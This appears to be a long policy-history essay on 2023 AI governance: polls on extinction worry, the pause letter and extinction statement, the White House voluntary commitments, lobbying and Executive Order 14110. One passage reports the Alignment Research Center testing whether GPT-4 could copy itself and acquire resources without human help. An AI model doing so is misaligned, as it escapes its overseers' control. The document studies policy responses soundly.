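| YouGov: AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction (Britain) | 7%, early 2022 | 17%, June 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, both letters |
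| Economist/YouGov: AI that writes text is bad for society (US) | 36%, January 2023 | 34%, May 2023 | Bing, GPT-4, pause letter |
| Data for Progress: support for a federal AI agency (US) | 62%, March 2023 | 62%, September 2023 | Most coverage of both letters |
| Rethink Priorities: worry at least "a fair amount" about AI (US) | 29%, April 2023 | 32%, June 2023 | Hinton's departure, extinction statement |
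| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race (US) | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 | Extinction statement, Bletchley summit |

The Monmouth result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the letters created the alarm. Most Americans were already at least somewhat worried about human extinction eight weeks before the first letter. The 11-point rise since 2015 exceeds the January poll's 5.7-point margin of error, although no one can tell how much of it came after ChatGPT. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll listed by AI Impacts, 50% already agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat.

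Pew's 14-point increase is the largest in the American series, and TechNewsWorld quotes Pew's Alec Tyson calling it "a notable shift in public opinion". The figure had barely moved between 2021 (37%) and December 2022, at most a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Everything else in the sequence happened before Pew asked again in August, so the increase can't be assigned to any one event. Concern rose by 19 points among people who had heard a little about AI and by 16 points among those who had heard a lot. This counts slightly against the letters as the main cause, since one might have expected them to have more effect on people who were following the subject closely.

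The evidence on the extinction statement is clearer, and it points to little or no effect on the American public. Rethink Priorities polled people three or four days after the statement appeared, while it was all over the news. It calculated that a person picked at random in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a person picked at random in April, where 50% would mean no difference. Its question was about worry in daily life, which could miss a change in beliefs about a distant catastrophe, but YouGov asked directly about that catastrophe and found concern three points lower in November than in April.

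Concern did rise in the British series. AI was the only cause of extinction that more people chose than in the previous round, and the share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose by 20 points, to 64%. YouGov carried out the later round just after the extinction statement, so it may have caught a temporary peak. For the earlier round, YouGov (2022) questioned 1,747 adults in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, so the letters may have caused much of the increase or hardly any of it.

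These percentages don't measure settled opinions. In its second April poll, YouGov found that 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason and 46% about AI ending it, which makes little sense unless mentioning AI made people worry more. The same poll found younger adults twice as likely as older ones to be concerned about extinction from AI, whereas Monmouth had found older people more worried. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 1% in a survey by Public First and 15% in the one by Rethink Priorities, even though the latter covered a shorter period.

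Agreement with the extinction statement was 55% in a YouGov poll in early June, 59% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 70% in July. The rise may not mean the campaign was gaining ground, because the July poll surveyed only voters and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, commissioned it.

### From cheating and jobs to extinction

The letters may have mattered more by changing what alarmed people. Early in 2023, much of the talk was about school essays and jobs. By June, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, doomsday scenarios were flooding the media, and Time had put the end of humanity on its cover.

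In an experiment described by Neuroscience News, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. The letters produced catastrophic headlines, so they probably had a similar effect on readers, though the polls suggest it was small or wore off.

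News coverage changed less than Freethink's description implies. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 400 sentences that mentioned both AI and some kind of danger. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third before ChatGPT to about two thirds afterwards. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the increase to particular abuses such as fraud. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sample, and the letters could have contributed to that increase.

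Opinion articles in Swedish newspapers, by contrast, put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Bruinsma and colleagues found this in a sample of 74 articles that were really about AI, published between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and people from NGOs wrote ten. The sample is small and from one country, but one might have expected the pause letter to have an unusually large effect in Sweden, because Max Tegmark, who initiated it, is Swedish and sometimes appears as an expert in the Swedish media.

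The public still thought mostly about AI's everyday effects. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 what first came to mind about AI, 52% mentioned things like jobs and society and 17% its apocalyptic potential. AI Impacts reported in September that Americans were more conscious of misinformation, automation and surveillance than of losing control of AI. Even the pause letter included older worries alongside extinction, such as whether machines should be allowed to spread propaganda and take over people's jobs.

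Critics nevertheless accused the letters of crowding out present harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said a "ghost story" was hijacking attention. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, tested the charge with Google search data. Interest in algorithmic bias and AI ethics was higher after the spring than before it. His statistical model linked greater interest in existential risk to slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a present-harms group. For most other subjects, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor drove both interest in existential risk and interest in the other subjects, which Grunewald concedes is probably false.

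Extinction seems to have become one of the public's worries about AI, but not the main one. The concern spread more among politicians, who began to mention it in speeches.

### Officials who cited the letters

On 17 April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament published an open letter. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were leading Parliament's work on the AI Act. They disagreed with the more alarmist parts of the pause letter but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention. They promised to write rules for powerful general models into the Act and called on Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit, but they did not ask for a pause.

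This shows that the pause letter reached legislators working on the Act within four weeks, but it is weaker evidence that the letter changed what they did. They were already amending the Act, and Corporate Europe Observatory's February report shows that lobbyists and legislators were fighting over general-purpose AI before the letter. The letter more likely prompted the call for a summit, because that request was new. Neither Biden nor von der Leyen took it up in that form, and Sunak hosted the summit that did take place.

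António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, referred to the extinction statement on 12 June, while presenting a policy paper on online misinformation and hatred. He said that scientists and experts had compared AI to the risk of nuclear war and that the world should take their warnings seriously. But the UN had obviously started work on the paper before the statement came out two weeks earlier, so he was citing the statement in support of a plan he already had.

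Von der Leyen went further in her annual State of the Union speech on 13 September. She quoted the statement in full and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, like the one that assesses climate science. Without the statement, she would surely still have talked about AI, since negotiations on the AI Act were under way, but she would have been much less likely to talk about extinction. In Britain, Sunak had responded to the statement within days and repeated its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

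In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven names the California congressman Ted Lieu and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, among the supporters of the extinction statement. Lieu's interest in AI predated the statement. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, he had introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, calling on Congress to examine AI. Other officials had also encountered ChatGPT before the campaign reached them, or at about the same time. Biden had tried it by early May, according to the White House.

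Quoting a letter shows that an official knew of it and saw no harm in quoting it. Showing that the letter caused an action would require a change of plan soon afterwards that the official's earlier commitments do not explain. Among these cases, only the parliamentarians' call for a summit and von der Leyen's panel come close, and neither is one of the four decisions governments made that year. There is better evidence that the letters changed what leaders were willing to say. A few months earlier, a Commission president would have seemed eccentric if she had warned of human extinction in her main speech of the year.

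### The scientists' names and the nonprofits' work

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that the nonprofits deserve little credit, because the scientists and heads of the labs supplied the authority and the nonprofits only collected their signatures. Journalists reported the extinction statement because of who had signed it, and hardly anyone would have noticed if the Center for AI Safety had published the same sentence alone. Hinton had received worldwide coverage four weeks earlier by resigning and giving interviews.

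*Why They're Worried* (2023), which examines why experts signed the pause letter, reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures and had their signatures weeks before publication. The paper credits these signatories with giving the letter the credibility that made it famous.

The Center for AI Safety also deliberately kept its statement to a single sentence. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", according to New York Times remarks quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). People who disagreed about the nature of the threat, or about what to do, could all sign, and more than 350 did. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* calls it a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, who had previously voiced their concerns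 only in private. A scientist who warns of extinction alone may look foolish, but that risk is smaller when three lab chiefs and two Turing Award winners sign the same statement. Because most signatories had other jobs, the list needed someone to organise it.

Critics thought the lab chiefs got more out of the arrangement than the nonprofits did. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports Whittaker's objection that some of the most prominent signatories ran the companies and could have paused development themselves. It also quotes the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, who called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". If the companies wanted governments to focus on future catastrophes instead of present products, the Center for AI Safety gave them a respectable way to argue for that. But they did not need the center's help to reach governments, since the chief executives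 of OpenAI and Anthropic had already visited the White House that month.

Without the nonprofits, Hinton and Bengio would probably still have given their warnings, and reporters would still have printed them. Another organisation might have gathered the names later in the year. But that spring there would have been no short text with hundreds of signatures for von der Leyen to quote and Sunak to echo. Those signatures may also have suggested more agreement than there was. *Why They're Worried* doubts that the experts who signed the pause letter supported it as fully as readers assumed. A politician who glanced at either list could easily have believed there was a scientific consensus, an impression that Hinton's interviews alone would not have given.

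## The AI companies' influence and the White House commitments

The White House had already asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to suggest rules for AI when the heads of the three companies signed the extinction statement at the end of May 2023. The July commitments were voluntary, so they needed the companies' agreement, unlike the year's other decisions, which governments could make over the companies' objections. Their agreement doesn't show whose idea the commitments were, or whether the companies promised anything they would not have done anyway.

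### From the May meeting to the July signing

The fullest account of the negotiation is *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Politico's profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led Biden's work on AI. In May, officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The officials told the four to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern the industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to.

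Reed gave Politico two interviews, so the profile probably leans towards the White House's view, in which officials set the companies a task. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, made the companies sound more willing. He told a podcast on 9 June that they were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). The administration had turned to voluntary promises partly because it feared ordinary regulation would be too slow. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) attributed the commitments to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying" but did not make clear who had lobbied whom.

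Most likely, the White House wanted a deal and the companies supplied much of its content. When critics called the promises toothless, officials replied that they were what was possible in a month, although about eleven weeks passed between the meeting and the signing.

Officials also consulted 20 foreign governments and, at the companies' request, held a separate meeting on cybersecurity threats, according to the fact sheet reproduced by AGORA. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders only in July, when the text must have been nearly finished. None of these accounts describes a safety nonprofit helping to draft the document, though Reed had met the Center for Humane Technology earlier that spring. A nonprofit could have sent officials suggestions that no reporter heard about, but there is no evidence so far that one did.

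### What the promises asked of the companies

Experts thought the companies' existing practices already reflected the commitments, according to *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. That is largely right, though more so for some promises than others.

| Promise | What some companies already did or wanted | What the promise added |
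|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts examine GPT-4 | Tests for a list of dangers in every major new model |
| Sharing information about risks | Four signatories launched an industry forum five days later | Telling other companies and governments about dangerous abilities |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | Weights are valuable trade secrets | A programme to detect threats from insiders |
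| Rewarding people who report faults | OpenAI started a reward scheme in April 2023, but it excluded harmful answers | Rewards for reporting unsafe behaviour, or adding AI to an existing scheme |
| Marking AI-made images and sound | Microsoft had helped found a body for labelling media in 2021 | Tools to check whether a company's own system made something |
| Public reports on models | Google researchers had proposed "model cards" in 2019 | Safety test results for every significant release |
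| Research on societal risks | Google and Microsoft had teams studying bias and privacy | No set amount |
| Using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Companies were already promoting such uses | No set amount |

A company could keep the last two promises by carrying on as before. The promise to share information may even have helped the companies, since competitors who co-operate risk breaking antitrust law. Ee and O'Brien suggested that the White House's endorsement might ease that worry.

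Red-teaming was probably the most demanding commitment. Outside experts need time with a model before its release, and a competitor may release its own model while they work. Detecting insider threats and building tools to recognise AI-made images also take money and staff. But as Bloomberg Government noted, the companies had to report risks such as bias but did not have to eliminate them, and they could release a model without an outside group's approval.

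Several competitors had to accept the same document, so it tended towards what the most reluctant of them would sign. Meta published the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were warier of doing so, and the document takes no position on publishing weights. It covers the marking of AI-generated images and sound but not of text. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether technical or political obstacles explained the omission. The Times called the agreed rules largely "the lowest common denominator" and said each company could interpret them in its own way.

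In the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a former official of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models, recalled that the administration negotiated with chief executives in 2023 for access to their newest models before release, mainly to test for dangers to national security. The July document mentions independent experts but doesn't give the government this access. Either the companies promised more in private than they signed, or the official is confusing these talks with later ones.

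It is hard to tell whether the companies kept their commitments, because most of the commitments did not require them to publish evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the seven original signatories and nine companies that joined later on 30 yes-or-no criteria, using what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, though they may have been protecting them without disclosing it.

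Two people independently scored every company and at first disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgments. Wang and colleagues blame much of this on ambiguous wording. They doubt, for instance, that anyone can say what it means to "advance privacy". They also could not establish whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises fit the first group's business practices better. One would expect this because those companies had helped to write the promises, although the first group also included most of the largest developers.

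Nonnecke (2023) argued in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that the commitments may have been the strongest steps possible, because party politics so often blocks AI legislation in the United States. If so, the commitments' weakness is evidence that the White House had little power over the companies without Congress, and not necessarily that the companies lobbied well.

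### What the Future of Life Institute had asked for

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter also called for watermarking, auditing and certification, a dedicated regulator, oversight of large computing clusters, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The White House commitments include watermarking and red-teaming by outsiders, which is a mild form of auditing. They omit the rest of the list, but companies cannot set up a regulator or allocate public money, so the omissions are weak evidence against the letter's influence.

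The match on watermarking doesn't prove much either. Technology companies had been working for years on ways to label media, and Reed told Politico that he worried about whether people could tell what was real. He could easily have asked for watermarks without having read the letter.

The White House commitments conflict with the letter's call to pause the training of more powerful models. They assume that the companies will keep building these models, which seven companies promised to test.

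### The charge of regulatory capture

On 16 May, less than two weeks after the White House meeting, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed safety standards, independent audits, and an agency to grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. Chief executives seldom ask Congress for a licensing agency, and many people suspected an ulterior motive.

They could draw on a well-known theory from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established companies often welcome strict regulation because it keeps out new competitors. An Associated Press article in Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), reported that some experts and smaller competitors feared the rules under discussion would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which could afford to comply.

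Stigler's theory fits Altman's proposal much better than it fits the White House commitments. The commitments required no licence, and they applied to models more powerful than any on the market, which few newcomers could have built. Microsoft also supported licensing, according to Bloomberg Government, but Anthropic did not, and Congress never created the agency Altman proposed. If the established companies were trying to use regulation to keep out competitors in 2023, they achieved little.

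The more common worry among specialists was that companies would get weak rules or none. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The paper counts a policy as captured only if industry influence produced it and it harmed the public interest. Most interviewees did not think this described US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had.

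The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The most common answers were:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a standard or a way of describing the problem | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research through funding and computing power | 10 |
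| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' respect for technical expertise or famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Wei and colleagues cite the White House commitments as an example of agenda-setting. A think-tank executive told them that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, because lawmakers looking for a starting point find one that companies have already accepted. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might like the law to require what it already does, since it would have little to change and its competitors would have to catch up.

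These counts measure what experts noticed, not what worked. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention the items on it. The study excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. It was carried out at RAND, which critics had accused a few months earlier of undue influence over AI policy. These facts don't make the findings wrong, but a study that looks only at companies' influence will not find much influence by anyone else. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, because companies that oppose regulation often make them.

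If the agenda-setting theory is right, the commitments should have delayed binding rules. The Times thought the companies hoped to "forestall, or shape" legislation by policing themselves. But the commitments did not satisfy the White House. Zients told Axios (*Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*, 2023) that the government would pull "every lever" it had and would need new laws, and Biden signed his executive order three months later. Congress passed no such law, but its members were already far from agreement before the commitments.

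The companies' control of information may have mattered more than any particular lobbying tactic. The legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is especially likely where technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies do. Officials who know they lack expertise seek advice from people who have it, and those people have interests to protect. The May meeting was a clear example, because the White House asked four companies to propose the rules for their own industry.

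OpenAI had also recently begun to publish less. It left the model's size and training data out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, which one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave as an example of a company withholding information. The July promise on public reporting covers test results, limitations and suitable uses, but not model size or training data.

*Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) makes the broadest case for the companies' power. It uses the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when three things coincide: a problem that people consider important, a workable solution, and a favourable political mood. Different people usually supply each one. For example, academics and journalists draw attention to problems, while consultants and administrators work out solutions. Large technology companies are active in all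 three, and Taeihagh and colleagues therefore call them "super policy entrepreneurs", according to *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, an article from the National University of Singapore.

The commitments fit this description well. OpenAI released the product that put AI on the agenda, and its chief executive suggested what to do about it and then negotiated with the president's staff. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. But being active everywhere doesn't guarantee success. Baumgartner and colleagues' study of 98 issues found that resources explained very little about who won.

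### How nonprofits' ideas reached officials through the labs

The commitments called for testing whether models could copy themselves. Hardly anyone outside AI safety was thinking about this danger in early 2023, and how it got into the commitments is unusually easy to trace. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It could not in these early tests. OpenAI described the work in its March report on GPT-4. In May, Altman told the Senate that safety tests should cover self-replication, and in July the White House commitments included such tests.

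A White House official might have read OpenAI's report without prompting from Altman, but either way the idea reached the government through a lab. It is the clearest sign of a safety nonprofit's influence in the commitments. It was also one of the easier things to promise, since the best model available had just failed the test.

Usually there is no such trail, because the labs and the safety nonprofits had been mixing for years. Open Philanthropy, for instance, had given OpenAI money. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and signed the commitments as head of Inflection, spoke of "we in the AGI safety community" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He recalled that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, had visited DeepMind nearly every week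 for years, though he wasn't sure how much practical effect the visits had. Two weeks before the signing, 24 researchers published a proposal for regulating the most capable models. The lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit, and others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the paper can't be divided into a nonprofit's part and a company's part.

There is a good argument for counting this kind of influence, since a counterfactual effect is no smaller when it passes through somebody else. If the Alignment Research Center had never existed, OpenAI might not have run the test, Altman might have chosen a different example, and the clause might well be missing. Leaving out such cases would also underrate nonprofits that try to persuade engineers instead of legislators.

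One argument against crediting nonprofits for the companies' influence is that the companies chose which ideas to use, so a lab's enthusiasm for a nonprofit's idea may mean only that the idea suited the lab. The companies adopted testing, which customers and investors also wanted, and ignored proposals that would have slowed them down. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had much weaker ties to safety nonprofits than Anthropic did, yet they signed the same text. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies can support people who already agree with them, so they need not pay anyone to change their mind.

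Indirect credit is also hard to limit. If the nonprofits deserve credit for what OpenAI told the government because they helped the company in its early years, they also deserve some of the credit or blame for ChatGPT. They would then be partly responsible for the public alarm and for nearly everything governments did about AI that year. It seems more sensible to count indirect influence only when a particular idea can be traced from a nonprofit to a lab and then into a policy. That would include the self-replication test but not red-teaming in general.

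The labs and the nonprofits also wanted different things. In April 2023 Altman said the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Suleyman expected to train models 100 times larger than the best existing ones within 18 months, and he saw no reason to slow down for about a decade. He told 80,000 Hours that declining to take part would not stop others from building such models, and that being "at the table" at the White House allowed companies like his to "shape the distribution of outcomes". He also thought talk of superintelligence had put policymakers off and warnings about misuse worked better. Wei and colleagues noted that companies that supported regulation in public were often much less supportive in private. OpenAI lobbied in Brussels for lighter requirements under the AI Act.

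The disagreement has lasted. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in an interview that no lab's chief executive wanted to hear the argument for slowing down unilaterally. In *The White House AI Action Plan* (2025), Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, criticised the companies' lobbying and asked them to make it consistent with what they said in public about safety. Anthropic came closest to the nonprofits' position in September 2023, when it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. But that left the company to judge when a pause was necessary, and none of the seven signatories of the White House commitments stopped training because of the letter.

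## How White House officials came to write Executive Order 14110

Biden could issue an executive order on any subject where the law already gave the government some power. The senior officials who have described the work say that ChatGPT astonished them and that the president told them to hurry. If they are right, Biden would probably have issued an order even without the safety nonprofits.

### Federal AI policy before ChatGPT

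The White House science office published the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, about eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. NIST's risk framework followed in January 2023, and in February Biden signed Executive Order 14091 on racial equity. A passage about discrimination in Executive Order 14110 names all three as steps the order would build on. When officials met tech chief executives in May, they told the companies to follow the Blueprint and the NIST framework, according to Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs*.

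Presidents had also issued orders on AI before. Pirate Wires, a publication critical of Biden's approach, says the first Trump administration "got the ball rolling". By December 2022, Stanford researchers were tracking how well agencies had carried out three earlier AI orders and laws. Another order during Biden's term would not have been surprising, though it might have been a modest one about agencies' own software.

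A separate group of officials worked on AI as a matter of national security. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls arriving at the White House in 2021 with a few colleagues who believed that computing power would decide how good AI became. They spent that year and the next working to limit exports of advanced chips to China, and the limits took effect in October 2022. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported them while most of the government was thinking about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

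Buchanan has an obvious interest in saying he was right early, and by the time of the interview, in late 2025, he was advising Anthropic and other companies. But the date of the chip controls is public record. Officials had taken that large step on advanced AI before ChatGPT, the open letters or any sign of public alarm.

It is less clear that the officials acted independently of safety nonprofits, broadly defined. The Washington Examiner found from government records that Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, hired Buchanan from that think tank. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and this funding may have influenced Buchanan's views. But he says he became interested in AI in 2014 or 2015, before CSET existed, so at least some of his convictions were older than the grants.

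### Reed and the lesson of social media

Bruce Reed, who led the work on the order, did not belong to either group. In Sidecar's *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, a podcast interview he gave after leaving government, he says he is "not a tech expert" and that his degree was in English. He became interested in technology when his children got their first iPhones. During Trump's first term he moved to California and helped write the state's privacy law. He also worked for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology. The nonprofit made him its head of AI in March 2025, according to its announcement, *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025).

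Reed came to AI believing that Washington had failed on social media, and so did Biden. The Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that the president thought the government had acted too late and that young people were now suffering for it. Other Democrats drew the same lesson. At a White House event in June 2024, the education secretary and several members of Congress all cited social media as a warning about AI (Hendrix, 2024, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*). This belief gave officials a reason to act quickly on AI whether or not they thought it could cause extinction.

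The best evidence that a nonprofit affected the decision to act is a meeting Reed had in the spring of 2023 with the Center for Humane Technology, which he had helped to set up. He told Politico that the meeting hardened his view. According to the center's *The AI Dilemma*, people inside the industry had come to it with their concerns, and on 9 March it gave a presentation that has since had 3.6 million views. In a talk that month, the center's co-founder Tristan Harris said half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from failing to control AI.

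A group worried about catastrophe, among other things, met the right official at the right time, and Reed says the meeting affected him. That is better evidence of influence than most advocates have. But the meeting hardened a view Reed already held, and he was listening to an organisation he had helped create, whose argument about social media he already accepted. The center also doesn't claim credit for the order. Its list of the presentation's effects includes briefings for governors but not the order, although the page ends by asking for donations and the center therefore had a reason to mention it.

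Harris also met Biden, in San Francisco on 20 June. He told NPR afterwards that he had concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy" and that the meeting did not focus on specific regulations (Connecticut Public, *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*, 2023). In other conversations with officials he had discussed the center's best-known proposal, making companies liable for harm their models caused. The order did not include it, and Biden could hardly have imposed such liability without Congress. The center may well have made Reed more determined, even so.

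### From the chatbot demonstration to the signing

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, showed him ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office that spring. She described the demonstration to Wired's Steven Levy in a 2024 interview that Ben's Bites reproduces. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a medal and joked about an old lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware. Prabhakar's team had the chatbot explain the case as if to a six-year-old, draft a Supreme Court brief about it and turn it into a Springsteen song. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog behind the president's desk.

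Levy dates the demonstration to March. A White House official told ABC News that it took place in April and that Biden saw fake videos of himself (Landers and Barr, 2023, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*). Both dates are within weeks of the pause letter, so we can't tell from the timing whether the demonstration or the letter affected him more. The content of the demonstration is more helpful, because it was about what a chatbot could do that day and how convincing a fake could be. Prabhakar says the main change in Biden afterwards was "his sense of urgency".

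Jeff Zients had become chief of staff in February. Several people familiar with the work credited him with speeding it up, according to a mid-2023 report on the website of KTVZ, an Oregon television station. The same officials would not describe the executive orders they were preparing. The attendance at the 4 May meeting with chief executives also shows how seriously the White House took the subject by then. Besides Harris, Zients, Reed and Prabhakar, the White House (2023) listed the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the president's chief advisers on domestic and economic policy as participants.

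By 20 June top officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI, and Zients's office was preparing a set of actions for the coming weeks, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). Politico's later profile reported three meetings a week, chaired by Reed. The June report is better evidence because it appeared four months before there was an order to take credit for. However, the White House supplied the information on the day Biden was meeting AI experts, when his staff would have wanted to appear active on the issue.

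Buchanan became special adviser on AI that same month, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024). He told ChinaTalk about a time in 2023 when "we were looking for things" to do on AI. One result was a government competition to build AI that finds and fixes software flaws, similar to one the Pentagon had held in 2016. The remark is casual, but it suggests that officials had decided to act before they had settled on everything they would do. Outsiders with ideas would have found a willing audience without needing to persuade anyone that the government should act.

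Barack Obama was one of the outsiders. Landers and Barr reported that he "helped draft" the policy, but the aides described him as giving advice. He spoke to company heads, researchers, advocates and congressional leaders, and he discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* adds that the two had talked about AI in 2022 and that Obama later joined conversations with Zients, Reed and Sullivan. Neither account identifies a sentence that he wrote. Obama's aides had reason to make his part sound large, and the White House had reason to agree because he was popular with Democrats. His most active involvement began in June, when officials were already at work, so he is unlikely to be the reason they started.

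Most of the remaining details come from reporting on the day of the signing. Boak and O'Brien report that the Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, as did Biden's council of science advisers. On 26 October, in a week that included a mass shooting in Maine and the Israel-Hamas war, Biden went over the order with aides for 70 minutes instead of the planned 30. These details would be awkward to invent because many people attended the meetings. The description of Biden as "profoundly curious" is less reliable, because aides were presenting an 80-year-old president to the public a year before an election and had good reason to portray him as absorbed in new technology.

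The most famous detail is that Biden and Reed spent time at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed told the Associated Press that "if he hadn't already been concerned", Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023) went further, saying the film had "helped inspire" the order. That explanation fails a hoop test, because officials had already been preparing federal action for weeks when the film premiered on 12 July. Reed's remark also implies that Biden was worried before he saw it. The anecdote does show that the idea of AI escaping control was familiar in the White House and that aides were happy to talk about it, which would have been less likely a year earlier.

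Reed, Zients and a few unnamed aides supplied most of these accounts, so the accounts' agreement adds little evidence. Boak and O'Brien describe "significant pressure from Democratic allies", meaning labour and civil rights groups, and mention no safety nonprofits. That omission may suggest the nonprofits had little influence, but Politico had published its article on Open Philanthropy's network two weeks earlier, and officials would not have been keen to bring it up.

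### What the order covers and who wanted it

*By the Numbers* (Stanford HAI, 2023) summarises the best breakdown of the order, a line-by-line tracker. Researchers at Stanford's AI institute counted 150 separate requirements for more than 50 federal bodies. The Congressional Research Service counted "more than 100 specific actions" (Harris and Jaikaran, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, 2024), so the total depends on what one treats as a separate task.

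Stanford's researchers classed 23 of the order's 150 requirements, or 15%, as concerning safety tests and standards, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Another 21 were about hiring government staff who understand AI. The sections on safety, innovation and government use together contain about two thirds of the requirements.

The table gives examples from the order's text in the Federal Register. Its last column lists groups whose known aims or meetings with officials fit each section, but that fit doesn't prove that officials were answering the groups' requests.

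| Section of the order | Examples of what it requires | Who wanted something like it |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Safety and security | Tests for advanced models, reports from developers, guidance on labelling AI-made content | Safety nonprofits, some AI companies, security officials; Biden himself on labelling |
| 5. Innovation and competition | Easier visas for AI specialists, computing power for researchers, attention to market concentration | Companies and universities; critics of big technology companies on competition |
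| 6. Workers | A study of effects on jobs, principles for employers | Unions |
| 7. Civil rights | Guidance on bias in hiring and housing, a report on criminal justice | The American Civil Liberties Union, fair housing groups |
| 8. Consumers, patients and students | Plans for AI in health care, transport and schools | Consumer groups |
| 9. Privacy | A review of personal data that agencies buy | Privacy groups |
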